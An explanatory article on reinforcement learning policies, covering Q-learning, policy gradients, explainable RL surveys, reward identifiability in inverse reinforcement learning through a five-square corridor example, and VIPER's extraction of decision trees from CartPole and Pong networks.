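# Reinforcement learning policies: how agents map situations to actions, and why people find learned policies hard to interpret

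## What a policy is and how an agent learns one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment. The environment is everything the agent acts on, such as a board game, a simulated maze, or a robot's motors and the room around them. The agent tries actions and receives only numerical scores in return, without being told which actions are right. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that the scores tend to rise. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can meet.

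Engineers write the learning algorithm and choose the score, but they don't write the policy. In a small problem, they can print the policy out and read it. In most problems of practical interest, though, the policy is a neural network, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a printout of its parameters. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) observes that such agents often go unused in the real world because what they do is hard to verify and predict.

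### The loop of observation, action and reward

The agent usually acts in a series of steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as a screen image or a list of joint angles, and takes an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. For a robot arm that moves parts into a box, the actions might be motor voltages and the reward +1 for each part in the box. For chess, the reward might be 0 on every move until the last, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The sequence of states and actions in one run is called a trajectory.

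Learning aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 only the immediate reward counts. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches a final reward of 1 in 15 steps collects a discounted reward of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps collects 0.84. That small gap is enough to favour the shorter route, so an agent can look as if it is in a hurry even when the reward has no term for speed.

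The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. The standard formal description of the set-up, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that once you know the current state and action, the earlier history doesn't help you predict what comes next. The state therefore has to include enough information to make this true. A photograph of a ball in flight doesn't include enough, because it doesn't show which way the ball is going.

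In symbols, a deterministic policy is

a = π(s)

with one action for each state. A stochastic policy is

π(a | s)

the probability of action a in state s, for instance 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. Some randomness is useful in training, since an agent that never varies its actions never finds out about the alternatives. When the agent sees the full state of a finite Markov decision process, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one.

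Reward is missing from both formulas. It shaped the rule during training, but the finished rule takes in a state and puts out an action, and an agent can go on acting after the engineers have switched the reward off. (There are exceptions, such as agents that receive past rewards as part of their input.)

Watching the agent has a complication of its own. The probability of a trajectory is a product:

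p(trajectory) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The π factors belong to the policy and the p factors to the environment. Someone who only watches runs sees the two multiplied together. For example, a robot that always ends up by the door may have a policy that steers it there, or the floor may slope toward the door.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

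Often the agent observes only part of the state, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it. An image of a door could come from many places, and each may call for a different action. With a rule that maps only the current image to an action, the agent can't tell these places apart, however well it learns the rule.

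One remedy is to let the policy depend on the whole history of observations and actions:

a = π(h), where h = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o at the current step)

The history gets longer with every step, so designers usually have the agent carry a summary forward instead. Call this internal state z. After each step the agent computes

new z = U(old z, last action, new observation)

and acts on a = π(z). In theory there is an ideal summary, the belief state, which holds a probability for every state the world might be in and changes by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. It contains all that an optimal policy needs. Murphy also calls its computation, together with that of the best policy, "wildly intractable". In practice a recurrent neural network (one that feeds some of its own activations back to itself at the next step) learns some update U of its own, and nobody specifies what the numbers in z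 stand for.

An agent with memory can therefore see the same screen twice and act differently each time, even without any randomness, so examining the screen alone won't reveal the reason.

Writers use these words loosely. Many papers call the screen image the "state", and Murphy uses the letter s for the agent's internal state in some formulas and for the state of the world in others. The distinction matters for interpretation because it determines where a cause of the action could be.

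### Learning by estimating values

When a chess program wins after forty moves and receives its +1, it has to work out which moves deserve the credit. This is called temporal credit assignment, and it is the biggest problem a learning agent faces, according to a 1996 survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning*. The two main ways of dealing with it produce different kinds of policy.

Value-based methods learn a value function, which estimates expected return. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. With accurate Q values for the best possible policy, an agent can act well by choosing the available action with the largest Q value, π(s) = argmax Q(s, a). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes such a policy as implicit, since the agent stores only values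 and derives the policy from them.

Q-learning is the classic algorithm for finding those values. After each step, in which the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′, it makes one correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The expression r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a fresh estimate of the value of a. It adds the reward received to the discounted value of the best next action, according to current estimates. The bracket is the fresh estimate minus the old one, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of this difference that is added to the old estimate. If the old estimate is 2, the fresh one is 5.5 and α is 0.1, the entry becomes 2.35.

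The rule updates the estimated values during the game. A reward at the end first raises the value of the action just before it. The next time the agent reaches that point, the raised value increases the value of the preceding action, and so on backwards. Early in training, most of the estimated values are wrong, so the agent has to try some actions that look inferior. Commonly, it picks an action at random with a small probability and otherwise takes the one with the highest value.

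### Learning by adjusting the policy directly

Taking the largest Q requires a list of actions to compare. A robot joint that accepts any torque within a range offers no such list, and Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason for the other family of methods, which suit continuous and high-dimensional actions. Here the policy is an explicit function with adjustable parameters θ, and training changes θ so that actions followed by high return become likelier. The policy-gradient formula gives the direction of change:

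∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) × Q(s, a) ]

J is the expected return, and E is an average over the states and actions that come up when the agent follows its current policy. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of a in s. Multiplying by Q(s, a) makes the step large when the action led to a high return and reverses it when the return was negative. Frequent actions appear in the average more often, and the logarithm divides out this effect so that they aren't reinforced more just for being frequent.

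Nobody knows the true Q, and the simplest substitute is the return that actually followed. It works, but it is noisy. In a won chess game every move gets a push upward, blunders included, and only the average over many games sorts them out. The usual repair is to subtract a baseline, the value V(s) of the state, which leaves the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If a state normally leads to a return of 10, training raises the probability of an action that led to 12 and lowers the probability of one that led to 9, even though 9 is a good return in itself.

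Something has to estimate V, so many systems train two functions side by side: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is the value function and serves to judge the actor's choices. Once training ends, the actor can run without the critic. (A further family of methods, the model-based ones, works with a model of how the environment responds, and some of these agents use it to search ahead before each move.)

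A value-based agent assigns a number to every action it could take, so someone trying to interpret its policy can see whether it ranks left far above right or rates the two nearly equal. An actor outputs only probabilities, which don't show what any action was expected to lead to. Even for a value-based agent, a Q of 8 shows how much reward the agent expects but not what event the reward would come from.

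### From tables to networks

When states and actions are few, Q or π can be a table with one entry per state or per state-action pair. This soon becomes impossible as the number of states grows. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and a picture of just ten by ten pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. No computer could hold a table that large. The bigger problem is that an agent would meet almost every state for the first time, and a table entry that training never updated still holds its initial value.

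Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, today usually a neural network, that has far fewer parameters than there are states. All inputs share these parameters, so correcting the output for one input also changes the output for others. Suppose the estimated value is a single parameter w times the distance to a wall. A bad experience at distance 3 lowers w, which also lowers the estimates at other distances, including ones where the agent has never been. Corrections in a large network also affect other inputs, but the network has many parameters and the effects are much harder to predict.

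This is why a network produces an answer, often a good one, for inputs it was not trained on. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s reached the level of the best human players after training on a tiny fraction of the possible positions. It may also play badly in a large share of the positions that never arise between strong players, and nobody could tell from its match results. Training corrects a network only on the inputs that come up, so two networks can give the same outputs on all of those inputs and different outputs on others.

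Murphy distinguishes two senses of generalisation. An agent may have to handle new states of one environment, such as a new position in the same game. Or it may have to handle new environments, as in a video game that generates a new level for every run, changing the layout and therefore the consequences of actions. An agent that does well in new states of a familiar environment may still do poorly in new environments.

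A network is harder to interpret than a table. Each table entry belongs to one state, so you can look it up. A network has no entry to look up for any one situation, because each parameter affects the response to nearly every input.

### What triggered an action, and what it is for

People who ask why an agent did something may want to know what triggered the action or what the action was meant to achieve. Qing and colleagues mention a navigation system that sends a driver on an odd detour without giving a reason, when the reason might be a simple precaution against congestion. The trigger may have been a high traffic reading for a road ahead. The goal may have been to arrive earlier or to use less fuel, and on most days the same roads would serve both goals.

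A question about what triggered an action is a question about the policy, because the policy is the link from situation to action. If the answer is that heavy traffic triggered a detour, one can test it directly by lowering the traffic reading, keeping the rest of the input the same, and seeing whether the detour disappears. This may be laborious when the policy is a neural network, but it is clear what would make the answer correct.

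π(a | s) has no term for an action's purpose. A claim about purpose describes a pattern across many situations. If the system takes a detour to arrive early, it should drop the detour when that road is slower, find another when roadworks block the first, and choose the faster route even when it uses more fuel. One detour can't establish any of this, and even a long record may not if the fastest route always used the least fuel. The claim also covers situations that nobody has tried yet, which makes it both more useful than a claim about triggers and easier to get wrong.

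The reward explains why training produced a particular policy, but it may not show which outcome the policy selects actions to bring about. If two outcomes always occurred together in training, rewarding either one would have led to the same corrections, so the finished policy may select actions that lead to the one the engineers did not have in mind.

### What counts as an explanation

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning, the field that studies these questions, have not agreed on its basic terms. Qing and colleagues quote one definition of explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an agent's decision, and another as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the result. A system can easily meet the second definition without meeting the first. For example, commuters predict the lift in their building very well, but most could not say how its controller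 works.

A policy can be called interpretable when a person can follow it from situation to action just by reading it, as with a short list of if-then rules. An explanation is anything that helps a person understand a policy. If the policy is not interpretable, the explanation has to come from outside it, after training. The surveys call the first approach intrinsic and the second post-hoc. They also distinguish local explanations, which cover one decision, from global explanations, which cover the whole policy.

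Unlike readable rules, post-hoc explanations can be wrong about the agent. A common method is to train a second, simpler policy to imitate the network and then read the simpler policy. Milani and colleagues point out that this helps people understand the imitation rather than the network. They are more critical of systems that learn from human examples to write a sentence justifying each action. These sentences can be plausible without being valid, and any trust they create is unfounded unless they are tied to how the agent actually decides.

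The broadest review of the field is Saulières (2026), *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers up to 2024. It sorts them by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and then by how they explain it. Under interpretable policies, it lists 54 works that learn a readable policy from the start and 34 that fit a readable substitute to an opaque one. Decision trees are the most common substitute, with 17 works. The count of 54 slightly overstates the amount of work on interpretability, because 20 of those works concern hierarchical policies, which split a task into subtasks, and Saulières counts only 12 of the 20 as focused on interpretability.

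Milani and colleagues, working from a sample of 49 papers, divide the methods by the part of the agent they explain:

- Feature importance covers the immediate context of an action, meaning which features of the input affected the choice.
- Learning process and MDP (the Markov decision process) covers the training experiences, or the parts of the environment such as the reward, that led to the current behaviour.
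- Policy level covers long-term behaviour, often through a summary. One method picks out trajectories through states where the gap between the best and worst Q is large, on the reasoning that the choice matters most there.

Feature importance answers the trigger question. No category fully answers the purpose question, though some methods in the other two come close. One of them splits the reward into named parts before training, such as speed, comfort and collisions, and learns a separate Q for each. A person can then see, for example, that the agent braked because the collision part outweighed the speed part. This helps, but it shows a trade-off between expected rewards, in categories the designer chose in advance. Policy-level summaries show what an agent tends to do, and the viewer has to infer its purpose. Milani and colleagues describe the policy-level category as less studied than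 the others.

Qing and colleagues object that the three categories overlap. For example, Milani and colleagues classify a policy written as a short program under feature importance, but such a program also lays out long-term behaviour. Qing and colleagues instead sort methods by agent model, reward, state and task, and Saulières reports that no taxonomy is generally accepted. The objection is fair, but the overlap does little harm if readers ask which claim about the agent each method supports. A readable program supports claims about what triggers the agent's actions in every situation it covers. If the policy is small enough to read in full, readers can check whether it also reveals a purpose.

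## A five-square corridor: a policy that can be read in full

Five squares lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a mark on square 5. The agent starts on square 1 and can step left or right. If it steps left from square 1, it hits a wall and stays there. Entering square 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

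The state is just the number of the square, so the Q table needs only eight entries, two for each of squares 1 to 4. Square 5 needs none, because nothing happens after the agent enters it.

### Two episodes of Q-learning

All eight entries start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. With every entry equal, the agent has no basis for choosing a direction, so suppose that in the first episode it happens to step right four times. The first three steps pay nothing and lead to squares whose entries are still 0, so they change nothing. The fourth pays 1:

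Q(4, right) ← 0 + 0.5 [1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0.5

Suppose the agent takes the same route in the second episode. The steps from squares 1 and 2 still change nothing. The step from square 3 now leads to a square whose best entry is 0.5, so two entries move:

Q(3, right) ← 0 + 0.5 [0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225

Q(4, right) ← 0.5 + 0.5 [1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5] = 0.75

The entry for square 1 first rises above 0 in the fourth episode. If the agent keeps going, and steps left often enough to correct those entries too, the table settles at these values:

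| Square | Left | Right | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 | right |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.81 | right |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 | right |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 | right |

The policy is "go right". The table also shows what triggers each step. On square 3, the agent goes right because 0.9 is larger than 0.729. We can see this without fitting a simpler model or guessing at anything inside the agent, so if reading a policy were enough to find out what it is for, it would be enough here.

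### Three purposes that fit the same policy

Someone who has only the policy could describe its purpose in at least three ways:

- Reach the mark.
- Reach the right-hand end.
- Get the episode over with, because each step costs 1.

With the step cost, the best policy is still to go right from every square. Going straight from square 1 to square 5 gives a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 = −3.439, while wandering forever gives −10.

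A reader who has the Q values can rule out the step cost as the reward used in training, because it would make the four entries for "right" −3.439, −2.71, −1.9 and −1. The Q values can't show whether the reward was for reaching the mark or for reaching the right-hand end, because in this corridor those are the same event and give the same eight numbers.

The three training objectives lead to different behavior if we move the mark to square 1, let both end squares end the episode, and start the agent on square 3. An agent trained from scratch in this corridor to reach the mark goes left, and one trained to reach the right-hand end goes right. One trained on the step cost has no preference, since both ends are two steps away.

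An agent using the old table in the new corridor, without further training, still goes right. The table has no entry for the mark's position, so moving the mark can't affect what the agent does. The row for square 3 contains only "step right", and it would be the same whichever of the two rewards had produced it. The agent's behavior is therefore not evidence that it was after the right-hand end all along, though an observer might take it that way.

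### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question, which is older than the name, to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching a controller that minimises it.

The founding paper in machine learning is Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Let R be the list of rewards for arriving in each state. The policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

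(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The matrices Pπ and Pa hold the probabilities of each next state under the policy's own action and under action a. The factor (I − γPπ)⁻¹ R gives each state's value, which is the discounted total reward from arriving there and then following the policy. So the condition is that, from every state, the policy's action leads somewhere at least as valuable as any other action would.

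A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this, because both sides are then 0. An agent that gets nothing whatever it does can't do better or worse, so any behaviour at all is optimal for it. Many less trivial rewards pass too. In the corridor, write r₃, r₄ and r₅ for the rewards for entering squares 3, 4 and 5. The condition at square 4 is

r₅ ≥ r₃ + 0.9r₄ + 0.81r₅

where the right-hand side is what the agent gets by stepping back to square 3 and then returning. With r₅ = 1 and r₃ = 0, this holds for any r₄ up to about 0.21. There could be a small treat on square 4 and the agent would behave just the same. At 0.3 it would shuttle between squares 3 and 4 forever and never finish.

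None of this matters much for copying the agent in the same corridor, since any reward that yields "go right" will do. Most of the early work had roughly this aim, according to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The choice of reward does matter for predicting what the agent will do somewhere else. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour can fail just when a government wants to use it.

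### Choosing the simplest reward

One response is to accept that many rewards fit and choose one by a rule. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. The usual version adds up, over all states, how far the chosen action beats the next best one, then subtracts a penalty for the size of the rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, explains the penalty as a preference for simpler reward functions. The rule at least excludes the zero reward in most cases, because with zero reward no action beats any other.

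On the corridor, the rule gives different results for the same "go right" behaviour, depending on settings that have nothing to do with the agent. If rewards can range from −1 to 1 and the penalty has a weight of 1, the rule assigns −1 to entering squares 1, 2 and 3 and nothing to squares 4 and 5. These rewards imply that the agent moves right to avoid the left side of the corridor, not to reach the mark. If negative rewards are forbidden and the penalty is halved, the rule correctly assigns a single reward of 1, to square 5.

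Later work makes other assumptions of the same kind. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward is sparse (zero almost everywhere) or has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns generate all of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) finds that constant rewards still fit demonstrators who make mistakes. It therefore adds constraints, then chooses the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform some policy assumed to be much worse. These are sensible ways to choose a reward and may often work well, but the assumption comes from the researcher, and the behaviour can't confirm it.

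### Watching the agent in several environments

Another response is to collect more behaviour from environments designed to distinguish between the candidate reward functions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the ambiguity that such experiments can remove from the ambiguity that they cannot.

Amin and Singh use "representational" for the ambiguity about rewards that experiments cannot remove. This ambiguity includes the zero reward, which fits any behavior in every environment, and changes of unit. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, much as prices in cents lead to the same purchases as prices in dollars. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial, and it mostly is, since rewards that differ only in unit always lead to the same choices.

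The proof that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged assumes that the agent goes on collecting rewards forever, so it doesn't cover tasks that end. Suppose every step in the corridor gives an extra reward of 0.2. Finishing from square 4 is then worth 1.2, but pacing up and down forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the best policy is to stay away from the mark. The two options are equally good when the extra reward is 1/9 per step. For the same reason, a constant positive reward doesn't fit "go right" here, although papers often list constant rewards among those that fit any behaviour.

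They call the removable kind experimental. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is mildly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it when doing so adds no steps. The agent's behavior in the original grid fits both explanations, but moving the walls can distinguish them. In one altered grid, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that y is rewarding and roughly how much less it is worth than x.

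If the experimenter can choose any transition rules whatever, a short procedure finds the reward:

1. Put two states side by side so that the agent can either stay where it is or switch to the other. Its choice shows which it prefers. Many pairs fit into one experiment, so each round halves the candidates for best state. The worst state is found the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds by repeated halving until the agent is indifferent. The odds at that point give the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

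The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the maximum error. With 100 states and a maximum error of 0.01, it is about twenty.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has this much control over an agent's surroundings, so they also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was 10 on one square, 1 on five others and zero on the rest. With a single maze, even their best estimate of the rewards was off by more than 5 on at least one square. They propose choosing each new maze so that the agent's response eliminates as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.

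One limit of this method in the corridor is that it attaches rewards to states, and somebody has to decide what counts as a state. If a state is just a square number, even a perfect series of experiments can show that square 5 is worth the most but not whether that is because of the mark or because it is the end of the corridor. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter has to include the mark's position in the state, which requires already suspecting that the mark might matter.

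The other limit seems more serious for learned policies. The method assumes that the agent acts optimally in every new environment, as if it had relearned or replanned each time. The finished Q table does neither, so it goes right from square 3 wherever the mark is. Even if the engineers had rewarded the mark, an experimenter who took that move for an optimal choice would infer a reward for reaching square 5 instead. The inferred reward may be a fair summary of how the table behaves, but it wouldn't be the reward used in training.

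### What can be learned from an agent's hesitations

An agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action is best. An agent with some randomness reveals more, because it takes a slightly worse action often and a terrible one hardly ever. Cao and colleagues study agents of this sort. Each one maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which leads to the policy

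π(a | s) = exp( [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / λ )

where Q and V include the bonus and λ sets the amount of randomness.

Suppose the observer knows such a policy perfectly, along with λ, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

in which v can assign any number to each state. Every choice of v gives a different reward, and all of them produce the same policy. Counting shows why something has to be missing. In the corridor the reward has eight unknowns, one for each action on squares 1 to 4. The policy supplies only four independent numbers, because the probabilities of left and right on each square add up to 1. Four unknowns are left over, one per square.

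The value function is missing, so the frequencies can't show whether a step right is rewarding in itself or leads somewhere rewarding. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes an extreme case where the reward is the logarithm of the policy. If a corridor agent goes right 90% of the time and λ is 1, a reward of −0.105 for every step right and −2.303 for every step left fits its behavior perfectly. This reward contains no mark or destination, only a preference for stepping right.

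This freedom also explains the penalty of 1 per step. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues on reward shaping. Under this theorem, if each state has a number Υ, called its potential, then adding γΥ(next state) − Υ(current state) to the reward at each step doesn't change the optimal policies. Suppose the original reward is rescaled to 9 for entering square 5, squares 1 to 4 have a potential of 10, and the end of the episode has a potential of 0. An ordinary step then gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the last step gives 9 + 0 − 10 = −1, so the agent loses exactly 1 per step until the episode ends. The two rewards could lead an agent that always takes the best action to behave differently only if something other than reaching the mark could end the episode.

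The same result had appeared in econometrics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and stresses that it holds however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from small tables to general state and action spaces.

Cao and colleagues also show that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching agents with the same reward act under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the environments are too similar, and the method fails, whenever one shaping term in the first and another in the second turn the true reward into the same false one. The approach needs an agent whose randomness has this particular form, because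 the observer will read any other kind of error as a preference.

### Agents that may be bad at getting what they want

So far the agent has been either optimal or optimal with well-behaved noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They write about people, who procrastinate, misjudge odds and forget things, but their argument applies to any agent.

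They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns a reward into a policy. A good planner finds the best policy and a poor one makes mistakes. An observer who doesn't know the planner can't rule out any reward at all, because for every reward there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy. For the corridor agent, all of these fit:

- It values the mark and plans well.
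- It hates the mark and plans as badly as possible, always doing the opposite of what would serve it.
- It has a reward of zero and a planner that puts out "go right" whatever the reward is.
- It gets 1 for each step right, and looks only one step ahead.

Most people would dismiss all but the first explanation as silly. The natural justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Turning "values the mark, plans well" into "hates the mark, plans perversely" takes only two minus signs, so the two programs have almost the same length. The zero-reward explanation is even simpler by this measure. A planner and reward together are enough to generate the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself,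 and the zero-reward explanation contains little else.

Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help. An agent that is penalized for reaching the mark, but always does the opposite of what its reward favors, will head for the mark in every corridor an experimenter can build. Whatever someone does to help the agent, some reward that fits the evidence makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

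Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their theorem is false in some contrived programming languages, because program length depends on the language. They also conjecture that the true account of a human being is much longer than the silly ones. Their arguments for this are informal and rest on how many biases people have and how much their judgements of rationality vary between cultures. The trick with the minus signs still works in the corridor, but these arguments don't apply there, because "value the mark and plan well" is a short program too.

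"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that observers need normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what agents tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply them. People often agree when they judge each other's aims, so they must already share some of these assumptions, and they presumably apply them to machines too. The engineer who built the corridor agent has better grounds than most observers for judging its aim, because the engineer wrote the learning algorithm and knows that it raises the value of rewarded actions instead of lowering it. The engineer can therefore rule out the explanation that the agent hates the mark, but still can't tell from this what the finished policy will do in a corridor it has never encountered.

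### A sixth square and a moved mark

If we add a sixth square to the right of the mark and start the agent there, the table has no row for that square. A programmer could add a row with both entries set to 0, but the agent's choice would then depend on how the program breaks ties, not on training.

A fitted rule does give an answer. Let x be the agent's square and m the mark's square, and compute

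score = u(5 − x) + w(m − x)

The agent steps right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. Training adjusts the weights u and w. With u = 1 and w = 0, the rule uses only the agent's position and heads for square 5. With u = 0 and w = 1, it uses the direction of the mark. Here is what each does, next to the table:

| Layout | Q table | Position | Direction of the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
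| Training: mark on 5, agent on 1 to 4 | right | right | right |
| Six squares, mark on 5, agent on 6 | no entry | left | left |
| Mark on 1, agent on 3 | right | right | left |
| Seven squares, mark on 7, agent on 6 | no entry | left | right |

Both rules pass the test with the sixth square, although the position rule does so without using the mark. An engineer who tried only that layout would see the agent turn around and walk to the mark from a side it had never been on, and might reasonably think it had learned to look for marks.

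More training in the original corridor can't separate them either. The mark is always on square 5 there, so 5 − x and m − x are equal, and the score depends only on the sum of u and w. A training method that follows the gradient changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference u − w keeps its initial value. When the mark moves to square 1 and the agent stands on square 3, the score is 2u − 2w, so that difference alone decides which way the agent goes. If the engineers set the initial weights at random, as they usually do with neural networks, the agent's direction depends on chance.

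This policy has only two weights, so anyone can see the ambiguity on paper and fix it by moving the mark around during training. Networks trained on the video game CoinRun have the same ambiguity, but they have far more weights and no short formula to inspect.

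## CartPole and Pong: rewriting a network policy as a decision tree

CartPole is a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole attached to it by a free hinge. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the usual rules. The agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and velocity. It earns a reward of 1 for every step. The episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, the cart gets 2.4 units from the centre, or 200 steps have passed.

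The four numbers vary continuously, so no table like the corridor's can list every state. A small network learns the task easily, but its policy is spread over thousands of weights. One response is to train the network and then look for a decision tree that makes the same choices. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing an input with a fixed threshold, and every path through the tests ends in an action.

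### How VIPER copies a network

The best-known method for this is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted policies that a computer could check for safety, and trees are much easier to check than networks. VIPER works as follows:

1. The network plays several games, and the program records each state along with the action the network chose.
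2. The program fits a tree to these records, adding one threshold test at a time to separate the states that call for different actions.
3. The tree plays the next games. In every state it reaches, the program records what the network would have done there and adds this to the records.
4. The program fits a new tree to all the records so far, and the last two steps repeat. At the end it keeps the tree that performs best.

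The third step matters because the tree makes mistakes that take it to states the network never visits. A good network corrects a leaning pole early, so records of its games contain few steeply leaning poles. A tree fitted to those records has few examples of what to do when it lets the pole lean.

Before each fit, VIPER also resamples the records so that a state s appears in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

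which is the value of the state minus the value of the worst action there. Suppose a state is worth 100. If the worst push leaves a value of 98, the weight is 2. If the pole is about to fall and the worst push leaves 5, the weight is 95, so the second state appears almost fifty times as often. The tree then spends its limited number of tests on the states where a mistake is expensive. (If the network outputs only probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q.)

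### Scores, tree sizes and proofs

In the video game Pong, each side moves a paddle to return a ball, and the final score runs from −21 to 21. Bastani and colleagues started from a network that scored a perfect 21 and extracted a tree of 769 nodes (tests and final actions together) that also scored 21. Without the weighting, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to reach that score. A tree of only 127 nodes scored 20, so gaining the last point took 642 more.

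A decision tree with a single test and two actions matched the network's perfect score of 200 on a version of CartPole in which the cart also had to move right.

Bastani and colleagues then checked several properties with automatic solvers:

- **Robustness in Pong.** For five game states, they computed how far the inputs would have to change before the tree chose a different action. Each answer took under three seconds. For a network, a solver took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and didn't finish the fifth within an hour.
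- **Never losing a simpler Pong.** They had no equations for the real game, so they wrote a version with a wall in place of the opponent. A 31-node tree played it perfectly in tests, but the solver found a losing case: when the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The network didn't lose in that case. After they added one test to the tree, the solver proved that it never loses, provided the ball starts in the upper half and isn't too slow.
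- **Safety in CartPole.** The solver proved that the pole stays up for ten steps, using a simplified linear version of the physics.

They also asked whether the CartPole policy brings the pole to rest upright. Neither the tree nor the network does, because a perfect score requires only that the pole not fall. Someone watching either one balance the pole for 200 steps could easily have assumed that it did.

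### A small tree for balancing a pole

Here is a hand-written tree with three tests (0.03 radians is about 1.7 degrees):

- If the pole leans left by more than 0.03 radians, push left.
- Otherwise, if it leans right by more than 0.03 radians, push right.
- Otherwise, if it is swinging left, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

If the pole is clearly leaning, the policy pushes the cart in the direction of the lean, so that the cart moves back under the pole. If the pole is nearly upright, the policy pushes the cart in the direction the pole is swinging. None of the tree's tests use the cart's position, so it can never affect the push, but nobody could be sure of that just from watching the cart.

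The agent was rewarded for every step it survived, and an episode ends if the pole falls or the cart runs off the track. The tree seems meant to keep the pole upright. Whether it also keeps the cart on the track depends on the combined effect of its pushes, which can't be read from any single line of the tree.

Another readable rule, from *CDT* (2020), is to push right if 3 × angle + angular velocity is above zero, and left otherwise. Suppose the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right but is swinging back at 0.5 radians per second. The sum is −0.2, so this rule pushes left, which slows the swing, while the tree pushes right. Both choices seem sensible, and we can't tell which policy keeps the pole up longer just by reading them.

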